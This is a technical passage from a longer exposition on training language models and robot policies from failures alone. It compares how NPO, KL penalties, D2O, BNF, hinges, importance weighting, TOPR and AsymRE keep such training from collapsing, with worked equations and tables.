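The team trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback after a round of imitation training. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part of DPO drove the model towards its final answers, and the negative part did not clearly shape the target. On prompts from a different dataset of helpfulness requests, the positive part at first moved the model towards its final answers while the negative part moved it away, but the two swapped roles later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change on the prompts from the different dataset,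 and the negative part moved it consistently towards its final answers only in the later phase.

Moving away from the endpoints isn't necessarily harmful. The team found that removing the negative part early in training, or the positive part late, lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that whichever part opposes the endpoints usefully restrains the other. They also tested a schedule that shifts weight from the positive part to the negative part during training. It can end on rejected responses alone, but only after the model has learned from preferred ones. This schedule improved win rates over standard DPO for three models.

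GRPO is a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Under both methods, positive updates moved the model towards its final answers, and negative updates mostly cancelled this out. The team suggests that negative updates help to keep alternatives available, which matters for diversity under on-policy training.

Wang and colleagues therefore warn against assuming from one step that the negative part of DPO or PPO must play the same role for a whole run, because the positive part keeps changing the model that the negative part acts on. They accept the squeezing effect as an account of a single update and find that negative-only training does have a steady direction. Their warning applies less to failure-only losses, which have no positive part. Even there, the five steps against A in the first example show that the most likely action, and so the one that gains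 the most probability, can change during training.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a number, such as a steering angle, and its policy is often a Gaussian distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training can change both. The log-density of a failed action a is

log π(a) = −(a − μ)²/(2s²) − log s + constant

Write D for μ − a, the distance from the failure to the mean. Minimizing the linear loss with step size η gives

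change in μ = η · D/s²

change in log s = η · (1 − D²/s²)

The first equation moves the mean away from the failure, and the push grows without limit as the distance increases. In a softmax policy, the push on the failed action's logit never exceeds 1. The second equation shrinks the standard deviation s if the failure lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. A smaller s makes both pushes stronger.

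The table shows five steps of size 0.1, starting with a failure 1.5 standard deviations away. NPO uses a β of 1 and multiplies both changes by W.

| Step | Distance, linear loss | s, linear loss | Distance, NPO | s, NPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.88 | 1.65 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 0.37 | 1.92 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.009 | 1.96 | 0.58 |
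| 5 | about 5,000 | practically 0 | 1.98 | 0.56 |

Under the linear loss, the policy looks reasonable for three steps, but by the fifth it concentrates nearly all its probability around an absurd command. NPO avoids this because the weight W falls very quickly as the failure's density drops, although the mean still moves slowly away from the failure.

A failure close to the mean instead widens the policy, at least at first. If it starts half a standard deviation away, it stays well within one standard deviation and s grows without limit. If it starts 0.9 standard deviations away, s grows until the failure is more than one standard deviation away, which happens after two steps, and the policy then collapses as in the table. So, much as with softmax, lowering the probability of a likely failure can spread a Gaussian policy, and lowering that of an unlikely one concentrates it, but the linear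 loss has no stopping point in either case.

*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean diverges even if s is fixed. Each step on a failure then multiplies the mean's distance from the failed action by 1 + η/s². With a step size η of 0.1 and s = 1, a hundred steps on the same failure multiply that distance by about 14,000.

One experiment tested whether distant failures cause the damage, using an artificial task with a Gaussian policy in which an action's distance could be varied without changing how bad it was. Removing the updates from distant failures prevented the collapse in performance, while removing those from nearby failures made little difference. Combining a moderate amount of negative training with successes earned more reward than training on successes alone. The results suggest that nearby failures carry useful information, and that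 the damage comes from continuing to train the policy away from them long after it has moved away.

Huo and colleagues therefore leave a failure's weight unchanged until its density falls below a threshold, then reduce the weight in proportion to a power of the density. NPO's W behaves similarly for rare failures, where it is approximately 2(π/ref)^β. The main difference is that rarity in NPO is relative to the reference policy.

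An older method specifies where the probability goes. In *PPO-CMA*, Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues (2018) observed that Gaussian policies diverge when training takes many steps away from the same bad actions, but not when it collects fresh data after each step. They proposed reflecting each bad action to the other side of the mean and training towards the reflection, with less weight for actions far from the mean. This assumes that if one side of the mean is worse than average, the other side is better. The assumption is false for a drone heading straight for a wide pillar, where steering slightly left or slightly right still leads to a crash.

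## Terms that keep the policy near the reference

A second term added to a failure-only loss can give training a stopping point, influence where the removed probability goes, or do both. Some popular terms do neither for the failed action itself, so its probability can still fall to zero. PMPO, a method from Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the clearest case to start with because its second term follows from the goal of training and has a known weight.

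### Deriving the penalty from successes

Let F(y) be the probability that action y fails, and let m be the reference policy's overall failure rate, Σ ref(y)·F(y). A reasonable target is the success-conditioned policy, which is the reference policy restricted to its successes:

q(y) = ref(y) · (1 − F(y)) / (1 − m)

A developer with examples of success could train towards q by ordinary imitation, which means maximizing Σ q(y) log π(y). Abdolmaleki and colleagues start from this objective and use the fact that the probability of success is 1 minus the probability of failure. Write f(y) = ref(y)·F(y)/m for the distribution of sampled failures. Then

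(1 − m) · Σ q(y) log π(y) = Σ ref(y) log π(y) − m · Σ f(y) log π(y)

The first sum on the right is −KL(ref‖π) plus a constant. Dividing by m and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimize:

L = Σ f(y) log π(y) + (1/m) · KL(ref‖π) + constant

This is the linear log-ratio loss plus a forward KL penalty weighted by 1/m. Successes now affect it only through the failure rate. Abdolmaleki and colleagues then replace 1/m, which varies from state to state, with a constant that the developer tunes, written λ here.

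### When the loss has a finite optimum

Leaving out constants, the loss with a general λ is

L = −Σ (λ·ref(y) − f(y)) · log π(y)

If every bracket is positive or zero, this is an ordinary imitation loss whose target is proportional to λ·ref(y) − f(y). The brackets add up to λ − 1, so the optimum is

π(y) = (λ·ref(y) − f(y)) / (λ − 1)

If even one bracket is negative, the loss falls without limit as that action's probability approaches zero, and there is no optimum.

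In the running example, B is the only failure, so f(B) = 1 and λ·0.2 must be at least 1, which means λ must be at least 5.

| λ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | no optimum | no optimum | no optimum |
| 5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.778 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

At λ = 5, which is 1/m, the result is exactly the success-conditioned policy. A larger λ leaves some probability on the failed action. In both cases A and C keep their old ratio of 7 to 1, so the forward KL term also determines how the probability taken from the failed action is divided between them.

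Rarer failures need a larger λ. It would have to be at least 10 if C were the only failure, but only 1.43 if A were. A constant λ is therefore a compromise across prompts. Suppose λ is 2 and the failing actions always fail. The optimum then still fails 80% of the time on a prompt where the reference policy fails 90% of the time, and there is no optimum on a prompt where the reference policy fails 10% of the time.

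A developer who knows how many attempts succeeded can avoid the compromise without keeping the successful attempts. The developer can divide the sum over failures by the total number of attempts instead of the number of failures, which multiplies the failure term by m. A KL weight of 1 is then correct on every prompt, at least on average over many samples.

The condition is different for a Gaussian policy, which can't remove one action without changing its whole shape. For a single failure at distance D from the mean of a reference policy with standard deviation s, the loss has a finite optimum only if

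λ > 1 + D²/s²

In the earlier Gaussian example, where the failure is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, λ has to exceed 3.25 for training to converge. At λ = 5, the mean moves 0.375 standard deviations away from the failure and the standard deviation shrinks to 0.74 of its original value before training converges.

### The λ sweep

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested KL weights (λ) of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 with three kinds of training data. The tasks were simulated control problems, such as making a humanoid figure run or stand. For each state, the reference policy proposed four actions and a learned value function ranked them. The top two counted as successes and the bottom two as failures.

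| Data used | Effect of the KL weight |
| --- | --- |
| Failures only | Needs a weight above about 1; without KL, training can quickly collapse |
| Successes and failures, weighted 0.5 each | Learns over a wider range, but needs more than 0.5 to do well on all tasks |
| Successes only | Makes little difference |

The bracketed terms λ·ref(y) − f(y) add up to λ − 1, so when λ is below 1 at least one of them must be negative, whatever the failures are. Any failure-only dataset therefore needs a λ above 1, though that isn't always enough, as B shows.

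Labelling the worse half of the actions as failures also fixes m at 0.5 in every state, so the exact weight is 2, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues used by default for failure-only training. With λ at 1.5, only actions that land in the worse half more than 75% of the time would lack a finite optimum. This may be tolerable in training because they also replaced the reference policy with a newer copy from time to time, which limits how long the policy can keep moving away from any one reference.

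The same threshold appeared in experiments with language models. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. Failure-only training was stable only when the KL weight exceeded the weight on the failure term, which again means λ > 1. These experiments are good evidence that the penalty is necessary, but weaker evidence about the right λ for data in which failures are rare, because half of the samples were failures by construction.

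### Calculating forward KL

The usual shortcut for estimating a KL divergence is to average log-ratios over samples. If the only samples are failures, the estimate of KL(ref‖π) is minus their average log-ratio. Adding this estimate to the linear loss with weight λ multiplies that loss by (1 − λ), so training would make the failures more likely when λ is above 1.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore calculate the KL exactly wherever they can. For a language model, they compare the two policies' full distributions over the next token, at every position of a sampled response, and add up the results:

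KL(ref‖π) ≈ Σ KL( ref(·|x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π(·|x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

Each term covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that the failed response didn't contain. Only the preceding tokens are sampled. The estimate is correct on average if the responses come from the reference policy. If they are all failures, the penalty keeps the policy near the reference only in contexts that occur in failures.

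The token-level version also makes the finite-optimum condition easier to meet for long text. With an exact KL over whole responses, a 200-token response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ would need a λ of 10²⁰. When the KL is calculated token by token along the failed response, the condition applies to each token separately. A token with a reference probability of 0.8 needs a λ of 1.25, and one with a probability of 0.01 needs 100. So with one failed response per prompt and a λ of 2, the loss still has no lower bound at any token that the reference policy gave a probability below 0.5.

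### Why reverse KL is a weaker brake

Reverse KL is the more common penalty in language-model training, but adding it to the linear loss doesn't produce an optimum at any weight. In the running example, reverse KL can never exceed 2.30 nats, while the linear loss falls to minus infinity, so no finite multiple of the penalty can offset the fall.

NPO's loss can't fall below zero, so a reverse KL penalty can keep the policy from abandoning B entirely, depending on β. Let b be the probability of B. When b is close to zero, the derivative of the NPO loss with respect to b is about a constant times b^(β−1). The derivative of the reverse KL penalty has the opposite sign and a size of about λ·log(1/b). If β is 1, the NPO term levels off at 10 while the logarithm keeps growing, so the penalty eventually outweighs the loss and the optimum leaves B with some probability. If β is below 1, the NPO term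 grows faster than the logarithm as b shrinks, so once b is close enough to zero, the penalty can't stop it from falling further.

The table shows where B's probability would settle after training, starting from 0.2. At every finite optimum, A and C keep their ratio of 7 to 1.

| λ | Linear loss, forward KL | NPO with β = 1, forward KL | NPO with β = 1, reverse KL | NPO with β = 0.1, reverse KL |
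| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no optimum | 0.020 | 0.00001 | falls to 0 |
| 2 | no optimum | 0.040 | 0.002 | falls to 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.088 | 0.047 | falls to 0 |
| 10 | 0.111 | 0.131 | 0.118 | falls to 0 |
| 20 | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.153 |

With β at 0.1, reverse KL fails to stop the decline when λ is below about 11, and prevents most of the forgetting when λ is only slightly higher. Forward KL gives NPO a finite optimum at every β and every positive λ, because the penalty becomes infinite as B's probability approaches zero.

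Forward KL's infinite penalty for removing B is the wrong incentive when B is something the policy must never do, such as revealing a person's social security number. The penalty balances the loss exactly only when λ = 1/m. Reverse KL allows complete removal for a small, fixed penalty and mainly penalizes other changes. It suits a developer who already has a bounded loss and wants to limit side effects.

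### Retain losses

NPO is often combined with a retain loss, the average of −log π(y|x) over retained text. If that text consists of samples from the reference policy, the loss equals the forward KL, KL(ref‖π), plus a constant. If people wrote the text, the loss pulls the policy towards that text instead, whether or not the reference policy would have produced it.

Which prompts the retained data covers matters more than this difference. Retained data usually covers different prompts from the failures. If the policy were a lookup table with separate entries for each prompt, training on those other prompts would not affect B, and the linear loss would still have no optimum. In a real network, all the protection comes from parameters shared across prompts. This fits the earlier result on TOFU, where gradient ascent made the KL divergence on the forgotten questions grow uncontrollably even with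 a retain loss. It also fits the result for the agents that could still do a task only when the retained data included another way of doing it.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a similar penalty in a robot-stacking experiment, where they couldn't calculate the KL exactly. They had labels for 40,000 of the 140,000 recorded episodes, but estimated the KL from all 140,000. The penalty therefore amounted to imitating every episode, including the failures, while the failure term cancelled the imitation of failures.

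Adding an imitation term to DPO can fail to prevent overfitting, even when preferred responses are available. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* examines DPO with a term for imitating the reference policy's own samples. Earlier proofs that this combination prevents overfitting assumed that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed. Language models with a fixed architecture don't satisfy that assumption, and the paper constructs a case in which the combination fails without it.

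### Self-generated responses as the preferred side

To avoid the collapse they expected from NPO, Duan and colleagues filled the empty place in DPO with K responses that the model wrote itself, y₁ to y_K. They call the loss D2O:

L(D2O) = −E[ log σ( (β/K) · Σ log(π(yᵢ|x)/ref(yᵢ|x)) − α · log(π(y⁻|x)/ref(y⁻|x)) ) ]

The general version allows a different reference policy in each half, but in the experiments both were the original model. K was 11, and α and β were both 0.1.

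The first half is a KL penalty in disguise. If the K responses come from the reference policy and K is large, their average log-ratio is approximately −KL(ref‖π). Writing r for the failure's log-ratio, the loss on one failure is then approximately

log( 1 + exp( α · (r + (β/α) · KL(ref‖π)) ) )

The inner bracket is PMPO's loss with λ = β/α. The rest of the formula always increases with the bracket, so the two losses have the same optimum for a single failure, if one exists. With α equal to β, λ is 1, which is too low for any failure the policy doesn't always produce. So by this approximation, D2O at its published settings still has no finite optimum, although the log-sigmoid weakens the push as it does in NPO. In the running example, setting β to 5α would produce the success-conditioned policy.

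In a related result, Duan and colleagues take a different approach and prove that the loss implicitly contains a penalty made up of both forward and reverse KL. An implicit penalty of this kind doesn't guarantee a stopping point, as DPO shows.

D2O, however, samples from the reference policy with instructions added to the prompts, including moral ones, to get varied and less harmful responses. The first half of the loss therefore also trains the model to respond without those instructions as it does with them. These samples serve as positive examples, although D2O needs no human-labelled ones.

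Averaging over K responses limits one harmful sample to 1/K of the pull but takes more computation, which Duan and colleagues list as a limitation. Their training set contained 168,000 responses, nearly all self-generated, for about 14,000 prompts. They produced most of the samples in advance and found that sampling from the changing model during training added almost nothing, which they attribute to how little of this sampling their compute allowed. Another possible reason is that the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over a policy's own fresh samples is zero, so imitating them doesn't push the policy in any direction on average. Only samples from an older or differently instructed model can hold the policy in place.

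### Losses that fade or switch off

Another approach is to change the failure term so that it needs no other term alongside it. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an asymmetry in the log-probability. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks as training makes the token more likely and grows as training makes it less likely. The paper's bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss makes the gradient shrink in both directions.

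For a failed response, BNF minimizes a weighted sum of log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. The failed token's weight is the smaller of π/ref and 1, where π and ref are the token's current and reference probabilities. The other tokens share the remaining weight in proportion to their current probabilities. Training treats all these weights as constants. The resulting push on the failed token's logit, before division by the length of the response, is

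- 1 − π, if the token is at least as likely as under the reference
- π · (1 − ref)/ref, if it is less likely.

The second expression falls linearly to zero as B's probability falls. If B is a one-token response, the push is 0.8 at the start, 0.4 when B's probability has halved, and 0.004 when that probability is 0.001.

BNF multiplies ∇ log π by a weight of 1 at the start, 0.44 when B's probability is 0.1 and 0.004 when it is 0.001. The corresponding weights for NPO with a β of 1 are 1, 0.67 and 0.010. BNF therefore resembles NPO with a β of 1, applied to each token separately. This matters on long text because NPO has a single weight for the whole response, while BNF stops pushing down a wrong name once it has become rare and continues to push down the other tokens.

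As with the linear loss, BNF's push on the failed token is never exactly zero, so the token's probability still falls towards zero, but very slowly. The other tokens' logits also still rise in proportion to their current probabilities. A step against B therefore still favours A, and BNF reduces the squeezing effect only by taking smaller steps.

Mao and colleagues built BNF partly because DPO tends to fail on mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may differ in one token. In their example, the two solutions are identical up to the last number, and the model gives the right number a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The solutions' log-probabilities therefore differ by only 2.8. Even if all of that gap came from training, DPO with a β of 0.1 would still push them apart at 86% of its starting strength.

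To test this, they trained two models on MetaMath, a set of synthetic maths problems, then had each write 16 solutions to each of 12,800 problems. For the next stage, they used up to four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem. DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly and then fell sharply. BNF avoided the collapse, and so did CPO, a DPO variant with an added imitation term for the preferred response.

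An earlier version of the paper, by Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), also tested BNF on unpaired data by deleting one response from every preference pair. The model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the length-corrected win rates come from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions.

| Training data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9 | 78.5 |
| No complete pairs | 49.3 | 80.1 |
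| Half of the pairs complete | 53.5 | 76.4 |
| All pairs complete | 54.8 | 77.0 |

BNF works without matching pairs. But the unpaired data still contained preferred responses to other prompts, so these runs don't show whether BNF would be stable on failures alone.

A hinge switches off completely. SLiC-HF, one of the methods that Mao and colleagues compare with BNF, minimizes

max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x))

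The weight is 1 until the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, then 0. A failure-only version would be max(0, r + c), which keeps the weight at 1 until the log-ratio r falls to −c. With c at 0.69, the loss would stop lowering B's probability once it had halved to 0.1, and would start again if other updates raised it above 0.1. Clipping, which replaces any log-ratio below −c with −c, has the same effect because the gradient there is zero.

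A hinge has a finite optimum and needs no reference-policy samples or full-vocabulary calculation. However, the developer has to choose c, and a value that suits one action may be far too small or too large for a page of text. The hinge also limits only the failed action, so it does not control how the freed probability divides between A and C.

### Early stopping

For a single failure, stopping training when the log-ratio reaches −c gives the same policy as a hinge. With many failures the two differ, because a hinge stops training on each failure once its own log-ratio reaches −c, while early stopping ends training on all of them at once. The log-ratios of failures that are easy to suppress may be far below −c by the time those of the hard ones have fallen.

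Knowing when to stop training is harder. The failure-only loss can't show when to stop, because it keeps improving while the model deteriorates. With gradient ascent on TOFU, the best stopping point followed no clear pattern. Even DPO, which also learns from preferred responses, can peak early. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, DPO's win rate on a summarization task peaked about halfway through the first pass over the data, varied a lot between runs at that point, and declined afterwards.

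A developer with no examples of successful actions can still monitor KL to the reference on prompts unrelated to the failures, since this requires no labels. This would not reveal damage that occurs only on the prompts that produced the failures.

### Chi-squared penalties

The same paper argues that reverse KL is too weak for a different reason from the one above: it charges too little when an output becomes much more likely than before. The paper's alternative is the chi-squared divergence,

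D(π‖ref) = ½ · Σ ref(y) · (π(y)/ref(y) − 1)²

Squaring the probability ratio makes large increases very expensive. The difference is clear from three policies that never choose B.

| Policy | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean removal of B | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| Always A | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Always C | 2.30 | 4.5 |

The penalty for always choosing C is 10 times the penalty for clean removal under reverse KL and 36 times under chi-squared. The two divergences differ far more when the vocabulary is large. A policy that always produces an output with a reference probability of 1 in 100,000 has a reverse KL of 11.5 and a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

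The paper's argument concerns rewards a model has estimated from limited data. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a reverse KL penalty of strength β can make an output up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Under a combined chi-squared and KL penalty, the maximum is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. An error in the estimated reward of one rare output can therefore give that output most of the probability under the KL penalty, but not under the combined penalty.

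The paper's example has four actions. One is a safe choice with a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. Two others are rare, one good and one bad, and with little data neither is likely to appear in a comparison. An unlucky fit can then swap their rewards. If the rare actions each have a reference probability of 0.05 and β is 0.1, the DPO solution gives the bad action a probability of 0.94. The chi-squared version gives the bad action 0.26 and the safe action 0.72.

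Chi-squared alone can set an action's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the step that turns rewards into log-ratios in DPO's derivation. The paper therefore keeps some KL as well. In practice, the method, χPO, replaces each log-ratio in DPO with

π(y|x)/ref(y|x) + log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x))

and clips the difference between the two responses.

On the summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with each method produced these win rates, as judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs:

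| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO does better when training is long or β is badly chosen. Part of this advantage comes from a stronger penalty, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL at the same β.

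Copying χPO's formula into a failure-only loss would achieve very little. The added term, π/ref, is at most 1 for a failure that has become less likely, and it approaches zero as the failure becomes rare. χPO's protection comes from the preferred response, whose ratio can grow. A developer who has only failures would have to add the chi-squared divergence as a separate penalty over all outputs. This penalty wouldn't give the linear loss an optimum, because removing B completely incurs a penalty of only 0.125. It would also do little against the squeezing effect, since A can become at most 1.43 times as likely as before. It would help most against likelihood displacement that moves nearly all the probability to an output that used to be rare.

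## Failures sampled from the current policy and failures from a fixed dataset

On-policy training uses failures that the policy has just produced, while off-policy training uses older failures or failures from another model. On a fixed dataset, the linear log-ratio loss has no minimum. But with fresh failures, the same kind of update lowers the policy's overall probability of failing, which can't go below zero.

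### Lowering the probability of failing

Let F(y) be 1 if output y fails and 0 if it succeeds. The policy fails with probability

P = Σ π(y) · F(y)

Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇ log π(y), the gradient is

∇P = Σ π(y) · F(y) · ∇ log π(y)

The factor π(y) is the probability that the policy samples y, so a developer can estimate the gradient by sampling attempts from the policy, adding up ∇ log π(y) for those that failed, and dividing by the total number of attempts.

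In the running example, let p be B's current probability. Each step lowers B's logit by p(1 − p) on average with fresh sampling, and by 1 − p with a dataset containing only B. These decreases are 0.16 and 0.8 at the start, and 0.001 and 0.999 once p has fallen to 0.001. The table shows B's probability after average updates with a step size of 1.

| Steps | Linear loss, fixed data | Fresh samples |
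| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.05 |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹ | 0.0005 |

Fresh sampling changes only the speed here. With small steps, the probability taken from B still goes to A, and C still loses probability.

Dividing by the number of failures instead of the number of attempts gives the gradient of log P, and log P has no lower bound. If B is the only failure, this is the linear loss again, and training pauses only when a batch contains no failures.

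Fresh successes and fresh failures also give the same update on average, because the probability of success is 1 − P. In the running example, both raise A's logit by 0.14, lower B's by 0.16 and raise C's by 0.02. The two estimates of this update differ in variance. If ∇ log π(y) is about equally large for successes and failures, each estimate's variance is roughly proportional to the share of attempts it uses. The failure-only estimate then has about 66 times the variance of the success-only one for a policy that succeeds 1.5% of the time, and about one-ninth the variance for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time.

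### NPO as approximate importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects old data by multiplying each sample's contribution by the current policy's probability for it, divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. If the data came from the reference policy, the weight is π/ref. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves the on-policy gradient:

Σ ref(y) · (π(y)/ref(y)) · F(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇P

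With β = 1, NPO's loss on a failure is 2 log(1 + ρ) and its gradient weight is W = 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = π/ref. Both are approximately 2ρ when ρ is small. NPO therefore gives a failure about twice its importance weight, ρ, when the failure is much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy. If this holds for all the reference policy's failures, the average loss over them is about 2P/m, where P is the current policy's failure rate and m is the reference policy's.

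In the running example, m is 0.2, so NPO should push B's probability down about ten times as hard as fresh sampling does. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, B's probability is about 0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005. These values are a tenth of those for fresh samples, as expected.

| ρ = π/ref | Importance weight | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1.82 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
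| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.77 |

NPO's weight is about twice the importance weight only when the ratio is small. The two weights are equal at the start of training, and NPO's is far smaller for failures that have become much more likely. The approximation also depends on β. At β = 0.1, NPO stays close to the uncorrected linear loss.

If people or another model produced the failures, π/ref isn't the correct importance weight, because ref isn't the policy that generated them. No weight can make up for failures missing from the dataset. If training moves probability from B to some new mistake, fresh sampling will eventually produce that mistake and the loss will penalize it, but a fixed dataset won't contain it.

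Long responses also make the importance weight unreliable, because it is a product of one ratio per token and its variance typically grows exponentially with length. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, therefore consider this correction impractical for language models. They also propose a minimal test of an off-policy method: its update should leave an optimal policy unchanged. They prove that, without a KL penalty, a method can pass only if its weights at the optimal policy are proportional to the importance weights, except where the reward equals the baseline and the weight has no effect.

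This test is easy to apply to failure-only training. If the optimal policy never fails, every failure has an importance weight of zero under that policy. NPO passes the test because its W is also zero there, while the linear loss fails because its weight stays at 1. NPO passes at any β, so the test doesn't help a developer choose β.

### Tapered weights for failures

REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, multiplies ∇ log π(y) by the response's reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the responses come from an older policy and the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The correct answers then contribute an ordinary imitation loss, and the wrong ones contribute the linear loss.

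The TOPR method gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure its importance weight, capped at 1. Without the cap, a failure that had become much more likely could dominate an update. TOPR doesn't apply importance weights to successes because they would make the model learn slowest from the good answers it rarely gives.

TOPR's failure term could serve as a failure-only loss. For rare failures, its weight is about half of NPO's at β = 1. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded because the weight can fall to zero. Any positive minimum weight would remove the bound.

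In the TOPR experiments, Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and each method trained the model on these solutions in a single pass. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first, then degraded it until most of its outputs didn't contain an answer in the expected format. PPO made little progress because it stops learning from a response once that response's probability has changed by more than a set amount. DPO did better, and TOPR did best. TOPR also substantially outperformed training on the correct solutions alone, so the failures helped.

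The importance weights probably matter more than the cap. Uncapped weights worked as well as capped ones under the default limit on gradient size. When the team raised that limit a hundredfold and used a dataset with 60% failures, uncapped training harmed the model, but TOPR still improved it.

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the weight given to successes. Accuracy peaked when successes made up about 10–20% of the total weight, whether the dataset contained 10% or 50% correct solutions. In a separate experiment, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with failures. Over several rounds of training, this raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. These results favour training mostly, but not entirely, on failures.

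### Shifting the baseline

Another way to treat failures cautiously is to change the baseline, a number V that REINFORCE subtracts from every reward. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) call this method AsymRE in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V = 0 trains the policy to imitate successes, and V = 1 trains it only on failures. The choice of V affects only the noise in on-policy training, but off-policy it also changes the policy that training ends with.

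Suppose the data came from the reference policy. Rewriting the reward minus V as (1 − V) minus 1 for each failure splits the loss into

m · (linear loss on failures) + (1 − V) · KL(ref‖π) + constant

This is the loss with a forward KL penalty from the previous section, with λ = (1 − V)/m. Lowering the baseline therefore has the same effect as strengthening the penalty. Le Roux and colleagues derive the same connection between baselines and KL. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise splits AsymRE into plain REINFORCE and a term for imitating an older policy's responses.

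The KL analysis showed when this loss has an optimum. For a policy with a separate logit for each action, Arnal and colleagues prove where training ends up even when no optimum exists. The table applies their result to the running example, with training starting from the reference policy.

| V | Equivalent λ | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
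| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (failures only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the baseline V can remove actions from the final policy but never add them, and C is gone by V = 0.5. Once V reaches the average reward of the data, 0.8 in this example, the final policy generally keeps only one action, however many good ones there were. Failure-only training is always in this range because it uses V = 1, and the average reward is below 1 whenever the data contain any failures.

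To test the theory on language models, Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They refreshed the policy that generated the data only every 250 steps. Rewards were +1 and −1, and they set V relative to the average reward for each prompt. All seven runs with V equal to the average collapsed, while seven runs with V 0.1 lower were more stable. Raising V above the average brought the collapse sooner. They tested shifts of up to 0.3, whereas failure-only training on a prompt with a 50% success rate would correspond to a shift of 1.

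*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a later, less one-sided comparison. AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4. But AsymRE scored lower than GRPO on three of the seven, all drawn from American mathematics competitions. On one of these, the 2025 AIME, AsymRE scored 14.2 and GRPO scored 18.5.

Cao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to lower the baseline in a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty. Lowering it adds imitation of the data, which discourages the policy from moving to responses that the data barely cover and whose quality it could easily overestimate. With the lower baseline, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, rather than every policy under consideration.

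AsymRE works best with more emphasis on successes, while TOPR works best with more emphasis on failures. Their different weights may explain this. TOPR stops pushing the policy away from a failure as that failure becomes rare, so it can safely include many failures. AsymRE keeps pushing at full strength until it gets fresh data.

Large training systems often generate responses and update the model at the same time, and the resulting delays can also upset the balance between successes and failures. *ASymPO* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the two groups entering the loss at different log-probability scales. If the system doesn't record the probabilities under the policy that generated the responses, the two groups have no common scale, and their contributions no longer cancel as intended.

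### Negative-only reinforcement for reasoning

The best-known evidence for failure-only training on fresh samples comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The models generated eight solutions per problem, a program checked the answers, and negative-only training used only the solutions with wrong answers. The researchers omitted the KL penalty, which they found gave better results. They kept PPO's clipping, which stops lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by 20% since the token was sampled.

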